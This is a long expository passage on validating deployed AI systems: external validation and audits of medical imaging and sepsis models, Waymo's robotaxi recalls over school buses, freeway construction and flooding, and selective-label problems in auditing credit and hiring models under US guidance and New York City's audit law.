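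That median comes from very few studies. The researchers screened 318 records, rejected 211 because nobody had tested the model externally, and found only six studies that met all the criteria. The largest fall was in specificity, from 94% to 70%, for a model that detects broken necks. Its external test used older patients, 50 with a fracture and 50 without, so the 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Suleman and colleagues say that specificity usually falls the most, but in their table it rose in two of the four studies that reported it.

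An earlier, larger review of 86 radiology algorithms found that 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 of AUROC. A hospital can therefore expect a small loss, but it cannot rule out a large one based on the average.

A cut-off that suits one type of mammography machine can be wrong for another. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial product on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine in a Swiss screening programme, and compared a single cut-off for all machines with a separate one for each. It found considerable variation between machines, but the sample contained only 130 cancers, or about 43 per machine type on average. If the product caught 80% of 43 cancers, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, so even a fairly large study of this kind cannot compare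 machines precisely.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. The system's sensitivity was 54.1% and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities are low because cancers that came to light later in the 39-month follow-up could count as misses. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases without letting it affect care. They found a distribution shift that the much larger test on past mammograms had not revealed, and it was large enough to require new cut-offs.

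Software on the mammography machine, which processes the raw X-ray into the picture that the radiologist and the AI receive, may cause such shifts. An update can alter that picture without any change to the AI product. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) set out to count these differences across the United Kingdom in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, using the standard test object that technicians image for routine quality checks. Hospitals can repeat this check after every update without waiting for cancers to appear, but it measures changes in the pictures, not in the AI's error rate.

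A test set can include many studies from a manufacturer but too few from one of its software versions. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection in which 71% of the studies came from Hologic machines and 46% came from a single software version. Another Hologic version had only 136 studies. At the rate human readers found in the British study, 7.5 cancers per 1,000 women, 136 ordinary screening examinations would include about one cancer. An auditor who reported results by manufacturer would have no useful estimate for that version.

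### The medical algorithmic audit

An AUROC would not have revealed most of these problems. A hospital or developer can look for them with the medical algorithmic audit proposed by Liu and colleagues, which has five steps adapted from a general method for auditing AI. Epic's first sepsis model can illustrate what each step might turn up.

1. Scoping defines the intended use and the intended impact, and anticipates harms. The intended impact of a sepsis alarm is earlier treatment, so an alert that arrives after the antibiotics has little value.
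2. Mapping traces the parts of the system and of clinical work that could contribute to an error. The auditor would notice that antibiotics are among the model's inputs.
3. Artifact collection gathers the documents about the product, such as a description of its training data. These would show that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes.
4. Testing looks for errors by examining individual mistakes, comparing subgroups and feeding the system inputs designed to mislead it. Here the auditor could score the model before treatment began, and separately for cancer patients.
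5. Reflection turns the findings into a plan. The hospital might change the cut-off, restrict the alarm to some wards or switch it off.

Liu and colleagues count a correct output as an error if the model reached it in a flawed way, because such a model is likely to fail later. By that standard, many of the sepsis model's correct alerts were errors too. Liu and colleagues also distinguish a single error from a failure mode, which is a tendency to fail under particular conditions. With a sensitivity of 33%, the misses could be scattered at random or concentrated among cancer patients, and a hospital could protect the patients at risk only in the second case.

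The auditor uses failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering, to list how the system could fail and what each failure would do to patients, and to decide which risks to reduce first. A rare miss that kills a patient can then rank above a common one that a doctor will correct. The hospital can also agree in advance on an error rate at which it will stop using the product.

Liu and colleagues warn that failure modes and effects analysis can be incomplete and hard to reproduce, so two teams may list different failures for the same product. A simple accuracy test does not have this weakness. They present the analysis as a way to guide critical thinking, not to certify that a product is acceptable. It therefore works better alongside a measured error rate than in place of one.

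### Testing in every hospital or in a shared laboratory

Nearly all these researchers recommend local validation, in which each hospital tests a product on its own patients. Many hospitals still skip it, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues. One test may not be enough. Michigan paused its Epic alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and a test on 2019 records could not have covered that change. Advocates of recurring local validation want hospitals to repeat the test on a schedule and after major changes.

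Instead of testing a product itself, a hospital can rely on a shared assurance laboratory, an outside organisation that tests products on behalf of many hospitals. The choice depends largely on how much the hospital can learn from a result obtained elsewhere, and on whether it could produce a better one itself.

Sample size is the best argument for sharing. The Massachusetts study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and usually rural. Together they had 11,215 visits in more than five months but only 102 cases of sepsis. That is enough to estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about 10 percentage points. One hospital with half the cases would have a margin of about 13 points and almost no information about subgroups. Cancer screening is harder, because a clinic that finds 7.5 cancers per 1,000 women needs about 13,000 examinations to collect 100 cases. By then, the maker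 may have updated the product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that makers of mammography AI regularly do this.

Local tests are also costly because they require staff who can match scores to outcomes and, for images, experts who can confirm the right answers. Valan and colleagues add that tuning a model locally takes expertise, personnel and computing equipment, and that they could not compare Sepsis Watch with rival products without further contracts and possibly fees. A laboratory could pay for much of this once, though the saving is smaller if each hospital still has to prepare its own records for it.

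A shared laboratory would also make results easier to compare. Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed because each used its own definition of sepsis. Tests of AI that detects diabetic eye disease have a similar problem. *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* lists studies from India, China, Africa and elsewhere. Some used stored images and others took place in clinics, and some compared the AI with ophthalmologists and others with trained graders. Most report good results, but a buyer cannot use them to rank the products because the patients and the standard of comparison differ. A laboratory could run every product on the same images.

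The strongest objection to relying on a laboratory is that hospitals train the newer sepsis model on their own records, so the versions at Emory and Michigan differ and a laboratory has no single product to test. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not say how well the model performs without local training, because all four sites had trained it locally. A laboratory's result would be more useful for a product that is identical everywhere, but it would still describe the laboratory's mix of patients, so it could not have shown that Michigan should use a cut-off of 14.

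A laboratory that collects records from many hospitals also has to protect a large store of private medical information. Its tests lose their value if makers can see the cases or submit products repeatedly until one scores well, just as public benchmarks lose theirs through contamination. Local testing keeps the records in the hospital, but the hospital may then be judging a product it has already paid for.

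The four-site sepsis study suggests a compromise. Its researchers agreed on one definition of sepsis and one method of analysis, ran the analysis separately at each site, and combined only the results, so no patient data left any of the four health systems. A laboratory could organise such tests for many more hospitals and supply the expertise that small ones lack. A small hospital would still have few cases of its own, but it could compare its result with those of hospitals that treat similar patients. However, all four sites were large health systems with research staff who could do the work.

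## Road vehicles: failures found in traffic

A hospital can run a sepsis model on last year's records without changing what happened to the patients, but developers of automated vehicles can test driving software on old camera and radar recordings only up to the moment when the software would have acted differently from the recorded car. If the car braked and the software would have steered, the recording no longer shows how other drivers would have responded. Developers therefore combine several kinds of test, each of which leaves out different cases.

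### Miles, tracks and simulation

Developers log miles on public roads, at first with a trained person at the wheel. These miles come close to the deployment distribution if the cars later operate on the same roads, at the same hours and in the same seasons. They rarely include dangerous events, and even common events can be missing. For example, a car tested in the United States only in July will encounter hardly any school buses, because schools are closed.

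On a closed track, engineers can stage a dangerous event repeatedly without risk to anyone, such as by pulling a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked van. Each run takes time to set up, so they can try only a few variations. In simulation they can try thousands overnight, but the simulated drivers and pedestrians have to react to what the software does. If real people react differently, software that passes in simulation may still fail on the road.

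A scenario catalogue links these methods. A scenario is a short sequence of events in traffic, which engineers commonly describe at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a car cuts in on a motorway". A logical scenario adds ranges for the speeds and distances, and a concrete scenario fixes one value for each so that engineers can run it. The operational design domain (ODD) determines which scenarios belong in the catalogue. A system that drives only on motorways doesn't need scenarios with tram stops, but a taxi that works at night and in rain needs both conditions throughout its catalogue.

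### What "coverage" counts

Coverage is the share of a list that the tests include, so a coverage figure means little until the developer names the list. The simplest list is the catalogue of scenario types. A developer who has tested 190 of the catalogue's 200 types has covered 95% of it, but may have covered a much smaller share of what happens on the road.

Another measure counts combinations of conditions. Suppose a scenario with a stopped bus has five parameters, such as the car's speed and the position of the bus, and each can take five values. That gives 5⁵, or 3,125, concrete scenarios. Engineers often settle for testing every pair of values, which takes only 25 well-chosen tests. But for any three parameters, those tests cover only 25 of the 125 possible combinations, so a developer can report 100% pairwise coverage and still have only a one-in-five chance of triggering a fault that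 needs three particular values at once.

A developer can also take new recordings and count how many events match an entry in the catalogue. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses past recordings to predict how many events will match no entry. It divides the number of types recorded exactly once by the total number of events recorded, which gives roughly the chance that the next event is of an unrecorded type. If engineers have sorted 100,000 events and 200 types appeared only once, about 0.2% of future events should be of an unrecorded type, or about 20 a week for a fleet that meets 10,000 events a week.

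The estimate does not show what those 20 events will be or how dangerous they are. It is also valid only if the driving stays the same, so figures from city streets do not apply to freeways.

A catalogue built from past driving has gaps for reasons besides rarity. Engineers who search recordings for hard braking and near misses will not find a car that drove smoothly past a stopped school bus. Recordings of human drivers cannot include situations that only an automated car creates, such as a police officer trying to wave on an empty vehicle. A software update can also introduce a failure in a situation that the previous version handled well, so a catalogue of past failures has no entry for it.

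### The 2018 Uber crash

The investigation of one older case did establish what the developers had left out. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark, multi-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue regulations, published its findings in 2019.

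The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a feature meant to prevent needless braking then delayed its response by a second.

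Uber's developers had in effect designed the software on the assumption that people cross only where it is legal, so no number of tests with pedestrians at crosswalks would have revealed the fault. The software was not the only cause of the crash. The NTSB attributed it primarily to the human operator, who was watching a phone instead of the road, and also criticised Uber's safety management.

### What the rules ask for

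UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, was the first binding international rule for systems that drive a vehicle without human control under some conditions, initially in slow motorway traffic. It includes track tests, such as another car cutting in, and requires the system to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, for a vote planned for June. The draft centres on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe within its ODD. It also includes physical tests, reporting once vehicles are in use, and an audit of the maker's safety management.

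Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. It lists a minimum set of traffic scenarios, and the maker must add any others that the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) requires. The suggested safety target is no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a maker would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this, so most of the safety evidence before launch has to come from scenario tests and simulation. Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act do not apply directly to such vehicles, which the Act leaves to vehicle law.

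US federal law does not require anyone to approve an automated vehicle's driving before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate failures afterwards. Companies must report certain crashes, and if they find a safety defect, they must recall the vehicles and file a report. States can add their own conditions, and California requires a permit for driverless operation.

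The US system produces good public records of failures but poor records of tests. The recall form has a line for describing the cause, and Waymo left it blank in its recalls over school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction. Waymo explained some of the causes elsewhere in the forms but did not describe the scenarios it had tested.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation into the incident the next month. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only one media report, of this incident, but the investigators thought it highly likely that there had been other incidents because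 the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo gave its explanation in the December 2025 recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software had long included features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road while the stop arm was still out.

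Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles.

Waymo's design accounted for school buses, and the company reported that earlier releases had not behaved this way. The fault occurred only when a bus was stopped and the software predicted that the car was obstructing it. Waymo may have left that combination out of its tests of the August release, tested it too few times to see the fault, or seen the car pass. The public record does not show which. At that citation rate, by the rule of three, it would take about 3.6 million miles of ordinary driving to have a 95% chance of at least one citation. A stress test made up of stopped buses would probably have found the fault much sooner.

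**The fix**

Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025, after what it called "successful validation". According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Before the recall, Tanya Topka, NHTSA's director of defect investigations, had written to Waymo about 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. The count had reached 23 by late January, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

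In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a website's account of the agency's filing. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

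The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the later period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost 51 weeks then passed before the query. If there had been 10 incidents in the first period and 15 in the second, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters even though most incidents came after the fix. This comparison ignores school holidays, which makes it too favourable to Waymo, and the growth of Waymo's fleet, which makes it too harsh. The later incidents do show that the fix did not fully solve the problem, which the validation had not revealed.

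At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

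A test of the driving software alone could have counted this encounter as a success, because the car stopped and requested help. The failure appears only if the test includes the remote assistant. Similarly, the failures in the British study of medical chatbots appeared only when members of the public used the chatbots. Waymo has not said publicly whether it included remote staff when it validated the fix.

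### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of service mainly on city streets. Adding freeways changed the deployment distribution, so Waymo's extensive street mileage was weak evidence of how its cars would handle freeway construction.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall in June, and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

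The 13 events are less informative than 13 independent ones, because 12 of them happened on two days. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same site, and they can keep making it until someone intervenes. For the same reason, one well-chosen test scenario might have caught several of these failures.

Freeway construction is common and easy to foresee, so it would be surprising if Waymo's catalogue had no entry for it. Waymo wrote in its filing that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones "and/or" had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards. Cars that failed to recognise a closed lane may never have learned that layout of cones. If they recognised the lane but entered it to avoid something else, they may have passed separate tests for each hazard without ever facing both together. The filing does not distinguish between the two failures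 or describe the tests.

The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave these zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Closed-lane incidents continued, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These led to another recall on 19 November. Waymo attributed the incidents to "unusual circumstances", reported no collisions or injuries, and was still working on a remedy (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Either the tests of the June update did not include these circumstances, or they did and the software passed. Waymo has published nothing that rules out either explanation.

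In mid-November, without waiting for the remedy, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide.

**The rolling roadblock**

Another incident involved a "traffic break", in which a California Highway Patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back the traffic behind it. A Waymo car tried to overtake, briefly using the shoulder, before the police blocked it.

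A traffic break has no cones, signs or fixed location, and someone building a catalogue from driving in other states might never record one. Of the situations in this series, it is therefore the most likely to have been missing from the tests, though Waymo has not said whether it was. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls first encountering one after moving to California and slowing down without knowing what it was. Human drivers can often rely on general caution in situations that no one has taught them to handle. A developer can test a system for the same ability by staging events that its engineers did not use in training, but a high coverage score on a familiar catalogue is not evidence of that ability.

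### Hand signals and floodwater

The other recall of 19 November concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions but then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

The car obeyed the officer's hand signals at first, so Waymo had evidently prepared its software for them. The difficulty began when the officer was out of sight but the instruction still applied. An auditor who tested the software on thousands of separate images of officers would have missed this fault, because it appears only in a sequence. A scenario test could include such a sequence, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether Waymo had run one.

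A May 2026 recall addressed Waymo cars that slowed but did not stop for flooding on higher-speed roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected that the water might be too deep to cross, and continued at reduced speed. The car recognised the hazard, so the failure was in its response. Waymo may never have tested a deep flood on a fast road, or it may have tested one and accepted slowing down as a safe response.

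As an immediate remedy, Waymo changed the ODD instead of the software, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. This resembles the decision to exclude endografts from the aorta product's intended use, but Waymo owns and operates its cars, so it can enforce the restriction itself. The restriction still depends on Waymo predicting where roads will flood.

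Waymo could have done something similar for school buses. Austin's school district asked it to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off, and Atlanta's made a similar request. Waymo declined in December 2025 because it believed the software fix was enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo would have lost rides at busy hours, but a pause would have protected children while others checked whether the fix worked.

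### Why the vehicle counts differ

The number of vehicles changes from one document to the next, mostly because the fleet grew and the documents covered different parts of it.

| Event | Vehicles | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus investigation, October 2025 | 2,000 | NHTSA's estimate of the fleet |
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Driverless cars that had the fifth-generation software with the fault |
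| Flood recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Driverless cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation system |
| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a driver |
| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Cars under review for the adequacy of the fix |
| Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 | Driverless cars of both generations |

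The Machine Record, an online register of AI incidents, mentions a press report that gave the total for the November recalls as 3,871 vehicles. The June recall had the same figure, so the press report probably repeated it by mistake. The query covers 172 fewer cars than the school-bus recall it reviews, perhaps because Waymo had retired some of the recalled cars.

A recall covers every car with the affected software, including those that never encountered a school bus or a closed lane, so these numbers do not show how many failures occurred.

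### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's main reply to its critics is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. Around the time of the first school-bus recall, it reported 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. By June 2026, the figure for serious-injury crashes had risen to 95%.

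These comparisons are better designed than a simple contrast with the national average. Waymo counts all its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, and divides them by the miles driven without a human at the wheel. It weights the human benchmark by area, as described earlier, and adjusts it for injuries not reported to the police. Waymo's crash reports to NHTSA are public, so outsiders can check much of the count.

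Insurance claims can be used to check crash rates without relying on police records. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million driverless miles and found two claims for bodily injury, compared with the 26 it would have expected from human drivers. Waymo took part in both comparisons, and their human benchmarks include drunk drivers and old cars. But the differences are large, and the insurance institute's separate analysis, described earlier, also found fewer crashes overall. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the roads where they have driven.

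A good average is still compatible with a serious fault in one situation. Suppose an automated fleet has 80% fewer crashes than human drivers everywhere except near school buses, where it has ten times as many. If 0.1% of human crashes happen near school buses, the fleet's overall rate relative to humans is

0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.21

The company could truthfully report 79% fewer crashes instead of 80%. A reader could not tell from that figure that anything was wrong near school buses.

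Waymo's actual failures affected the average even less. None of the 12 cited passes of a school bus led to a collision, and neither did the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November. A crash rate does not distinguish these events from safe driving. Cameras on the buses recorded the Austin violations, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first event it linked to the fault. Auditors who relied on crash statistics would have found neither problem until a crash occurred.

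Human drivers also pass school buses. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. Waymo's cars may therefore be better than human drivers around school buses on average, as the company claimed, even though they still make mistakes. Waymo can also correct a fault in every car within days, which no one can do for human drivers. The November 2025 update took 12 days to reach the whole affected fleet.

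A fast correction is an advantage only if it works, and Waymo had to revisit how its cars handled both school buses and freeway construction after saying that it had updated the fleet. A rate per encounter would be more informative than either a crash average or a count of incidents. If Waymo published how many stopped school buses its cars met before and after 17 November 2025, and how many they passed illegally, outsiders could calculate how much the fix had helped. Bus cameras can capture some of the illegal passes, but only Waymo has the records needed to count the encounters.

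## Hiring and lending: audits with missing outcomes

A lender auditing its credit model learns who repays only among the applicants it accepted, and an employer learns who does the job well only among the people it hired. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the true outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. However good its records are, the lender cannot count its model's errors across all applicants the way Waymo could count how many school buses its cars met and how many they passed illegally. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of selective labels from credit, hiring, medical testing and child welfare.

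The bone-density test described earlier was also missing outcomes, because only patients whom doctors had sent for a DXA scan had a confirmed answer. But someone could have measured the other patients' bone density, whereas a rejected borrower has no repayment record to find. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a paper on automated cryptocurrency trading, makes the same contrast. A trader who decides against a token can still watch its price, but a rejected applicant's outcome does not exist unless someone arranges to observe it.

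### A model that looks 95% accurate

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender accepts the 600 who its model predicts will repay and rejects the other 400.

| | Would repay | Would default | Model's predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 accepted | 570 | 30 | 95% |
| 400 rejected | 240 | 160 | 40% |
| **All 1,000** | **810** | **190** | **73%** |

The lender sees only the first row. That row is consistent with any accuracy over all applicants from 57%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 97%, if none would have. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states the general result that data with selective labels cannot determine a model's average error without further assumptions.

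More data on accepted applicants would not help. Suppose 300 of the rejected applicants had recently moved to the country and had no credit history, which the model treated as a sign of risk, and 225 of them would have repaid. The lender accepts no such applicants, so they are out-of-distribution relative to the test data.

Selective labels can also make a new model look safer than it is. If a lender tests the new model on borrowers whom the old model accepted, the test excludes most of the people on whom the new model could make an expensive mistake. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated this. When the model was tested on previously accepted applicants, the default rate among those it would accept appeared to be about 1.4%. The rate was about 21% when the model was tested on new applicants.

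The study also used real data from the lender Monedo, which had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of those, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of the borrowers it had accepted normally. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so if the two samples are comparable, 73% to 84% of those it rejected would have defaulted. Most rejections would then have been right, but 16% to 27% of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

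### Inferring the missing outcomes

The cheapest remedy is reject inference, which uses the repayment records of accepted applicants to estimate how rejected ones would have repaid. It requires only an analyst and data the lender already has. The usual assumption is that accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded details repay at the same rate. This assumption fails if staff overrule the model for reasons missing from the data. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a lender that manually rejects people with a court judgment against them. The method also needs some accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones, and the invented lender has none for its newcomers.

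Even the details recorded for both accepted and rejected applicants may not be comparable. *Hidden Tails* (2026) used public files of US loans issued and applications rejected in 2012. The rejected file gives the amount each person requested, but the amount in the issued file may be lower because the lender reduced it. The two files also record credit scores differently.

At Monedo, only four of the correction methods that Kozodoi and colleagues tried produced a better model than ignoring the rejected applicants. The worst method labeled every rejected applicant a defaulter, which lowered the model's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.67. Inferring the outcomes of rejected applicants was more useful for testing a model than for building one. Their testing method estimates each rejected applicant's chance of default, draws outcomes at random from those chances many times, and averages the model's results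 on accepted and rejected applicants combined. Its estimates of AUROC were typically off by about 0.01, compared with 0.12 for a test on accepted applicants alone. Reweighting the accepted applicants did no better than ignoring the rejected ones, which would be expected if many rejected applicants had no counterpart among the accepted. The result comes from one lender, and the method depends on how good the estimated chances of default are, although in simulations even poor estimates were better than none.

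Some statisticians try to avoid the usual assumption with a "shadow variable", a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on the lender's decision. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found no usable shadow variable in two credit datasets. This is because a lender that wants to predict repayment will base its decision on any characteristic that predicts it.

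Inference can also become circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small Malaysian businesses that was built on approved applicants and then used to score 264 rejected ones. The model rated none of them low-risk, and the paper takes this as evidence that the rejections reflected real credit risk. But nobody observed whether those businesses would have repaid. The invented lender's model would also rate all 400 rejected applicants as risky, and would be wrong about 240 of them.

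Another method uses disagreement between loan officers. If a lender assigns applications to officers at random, lenient officers will accept some applicants whom strict officers would have rejected, and the lender can see how those applicants repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tested this on 10,459 approved home loans, with ten simulated officers. The method costs little where officers already differ, but it provides no direct evidence about applicants whom every officer would reject.

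### Accepting a few at random, or buying their later records

Random acceptance needs the weakest assumptions. If the invented lender approved 50 of its 400 rejected applicants at random and 30 of them repaid, it would estimate that 60% of the rejected would repay, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 74%. That interval is wide, but it is enough to show that the model is badly wrong about them. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls a comparison on such a sample the "acid test" of reject inference, and warns that collecting one is very costly. Monedo's random sample of 1,967 loans produced about 1,300 defaults, compared with about 770 at its usual default rate. Borrowers who default can also be left with debt and a damaged credit record. A lender can reduce the cost by sampling only people just below its cut-off, but the result then applies only to them.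 An employer would have to pay months of salary for each random acceptance, so even a sample of 50 would be hard to justify.

A lender can instead buy credit-bureau data and check whether the people it rejected later repaid loans from other companies. This assumes they would have done the same with its own loan, though the other loan may have been smaller or cheaper, or the person's income may have changed. It also brings back selective labels, because the bureau has repayment records only for people whom another lender accepted. Suppose 120 of the 400 rejected applicants got a loan elsewhere and 108 of them repaid. The lender would conclude from the purchased data that 90% of the rejected applicants were good risks, when the true figure was 60%. The lender also has to pay for the records, wait until the loans are repaid or default, and have a legal right to look people up after rejecting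 them.

Lenders sometimes buy a bureau's credit score for each rejected applicant instead, and use it to label the person a likely payer or defaulter. This covers more people, but a credit score is itself a prediction, so an audit that treats it as the actual outcome measures how closely two models' predictions match.

### What US bank supervisors ask for

SR 11-7, issued in April 2011, was the main US guidance on testing bank models until 17 April 2026, when three federal bank supervisors issued new guidance, SR 26-2. The three were the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Federal Reserve's cover letter lists SR 11-7 as superseded. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance to examiners on credit-scoring models.

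The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says testing "may include" out-of-sample tests (on cases not used to build the model) and out-of-time tests (on cases from another period). Under the guidance, validation includes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's predictions with what happened. It says banks should consider further analysis when they extend a model beyond its original purpose. For models that banks buy, it says sound practice includes understanding the data the vendor used and checking the results in the bank's own use.

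The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI, on which the agencies plan to ask for information.

The guidance does not mention rejected applicants, so the hypothetical lender could follow all of it without learning anything about them. It could test its model on accepted borrowers held back from development, then on next year's accepted borrowers, comparing predictions with repayments. If conditions stayed the same, the result would be about 95% in every test.

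### New York City's bias audit

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that comparing how often two groups are accepted doesn't require knowing who would have repaid, but comparing their error rates does. New York City chose to compare selection rates when it became the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software.

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its detailed rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

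The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moved forward, and divides it by the rate of the most-selected group to get the impact ratio. In the city's example, the tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

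If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences at the cutoff the employer actually uses. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while hardly anyone from one of them is interviewed.

The law sets no minimum ratio. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but such a ratio does not prove discrimination. A ratio of 0.7 for women could mean that the tool undervalues good female applicants or that fewer of the women who applied were qualified. A high ratio is also ambiguous, because a tool that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample but be useless for finding good employees. If the audit finds that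 selection rates differ, that is a good reason to investigate, but the audit cannot establish whether the tool selected the right people.

### Whose applicants the ratio describes

The city's rule distinguishes "historical data", which come from real use of the tool, from "test data", which here means any other data. An employer's choice between them depends on how long it has used the tool.

| Employer's situation | Data the audit may use |
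|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Other employers' historical data, or test data |
| Has used it, but has too few cases for a "statistically significant" audit | Pooled historical data to which it has contributed its own, or test data |
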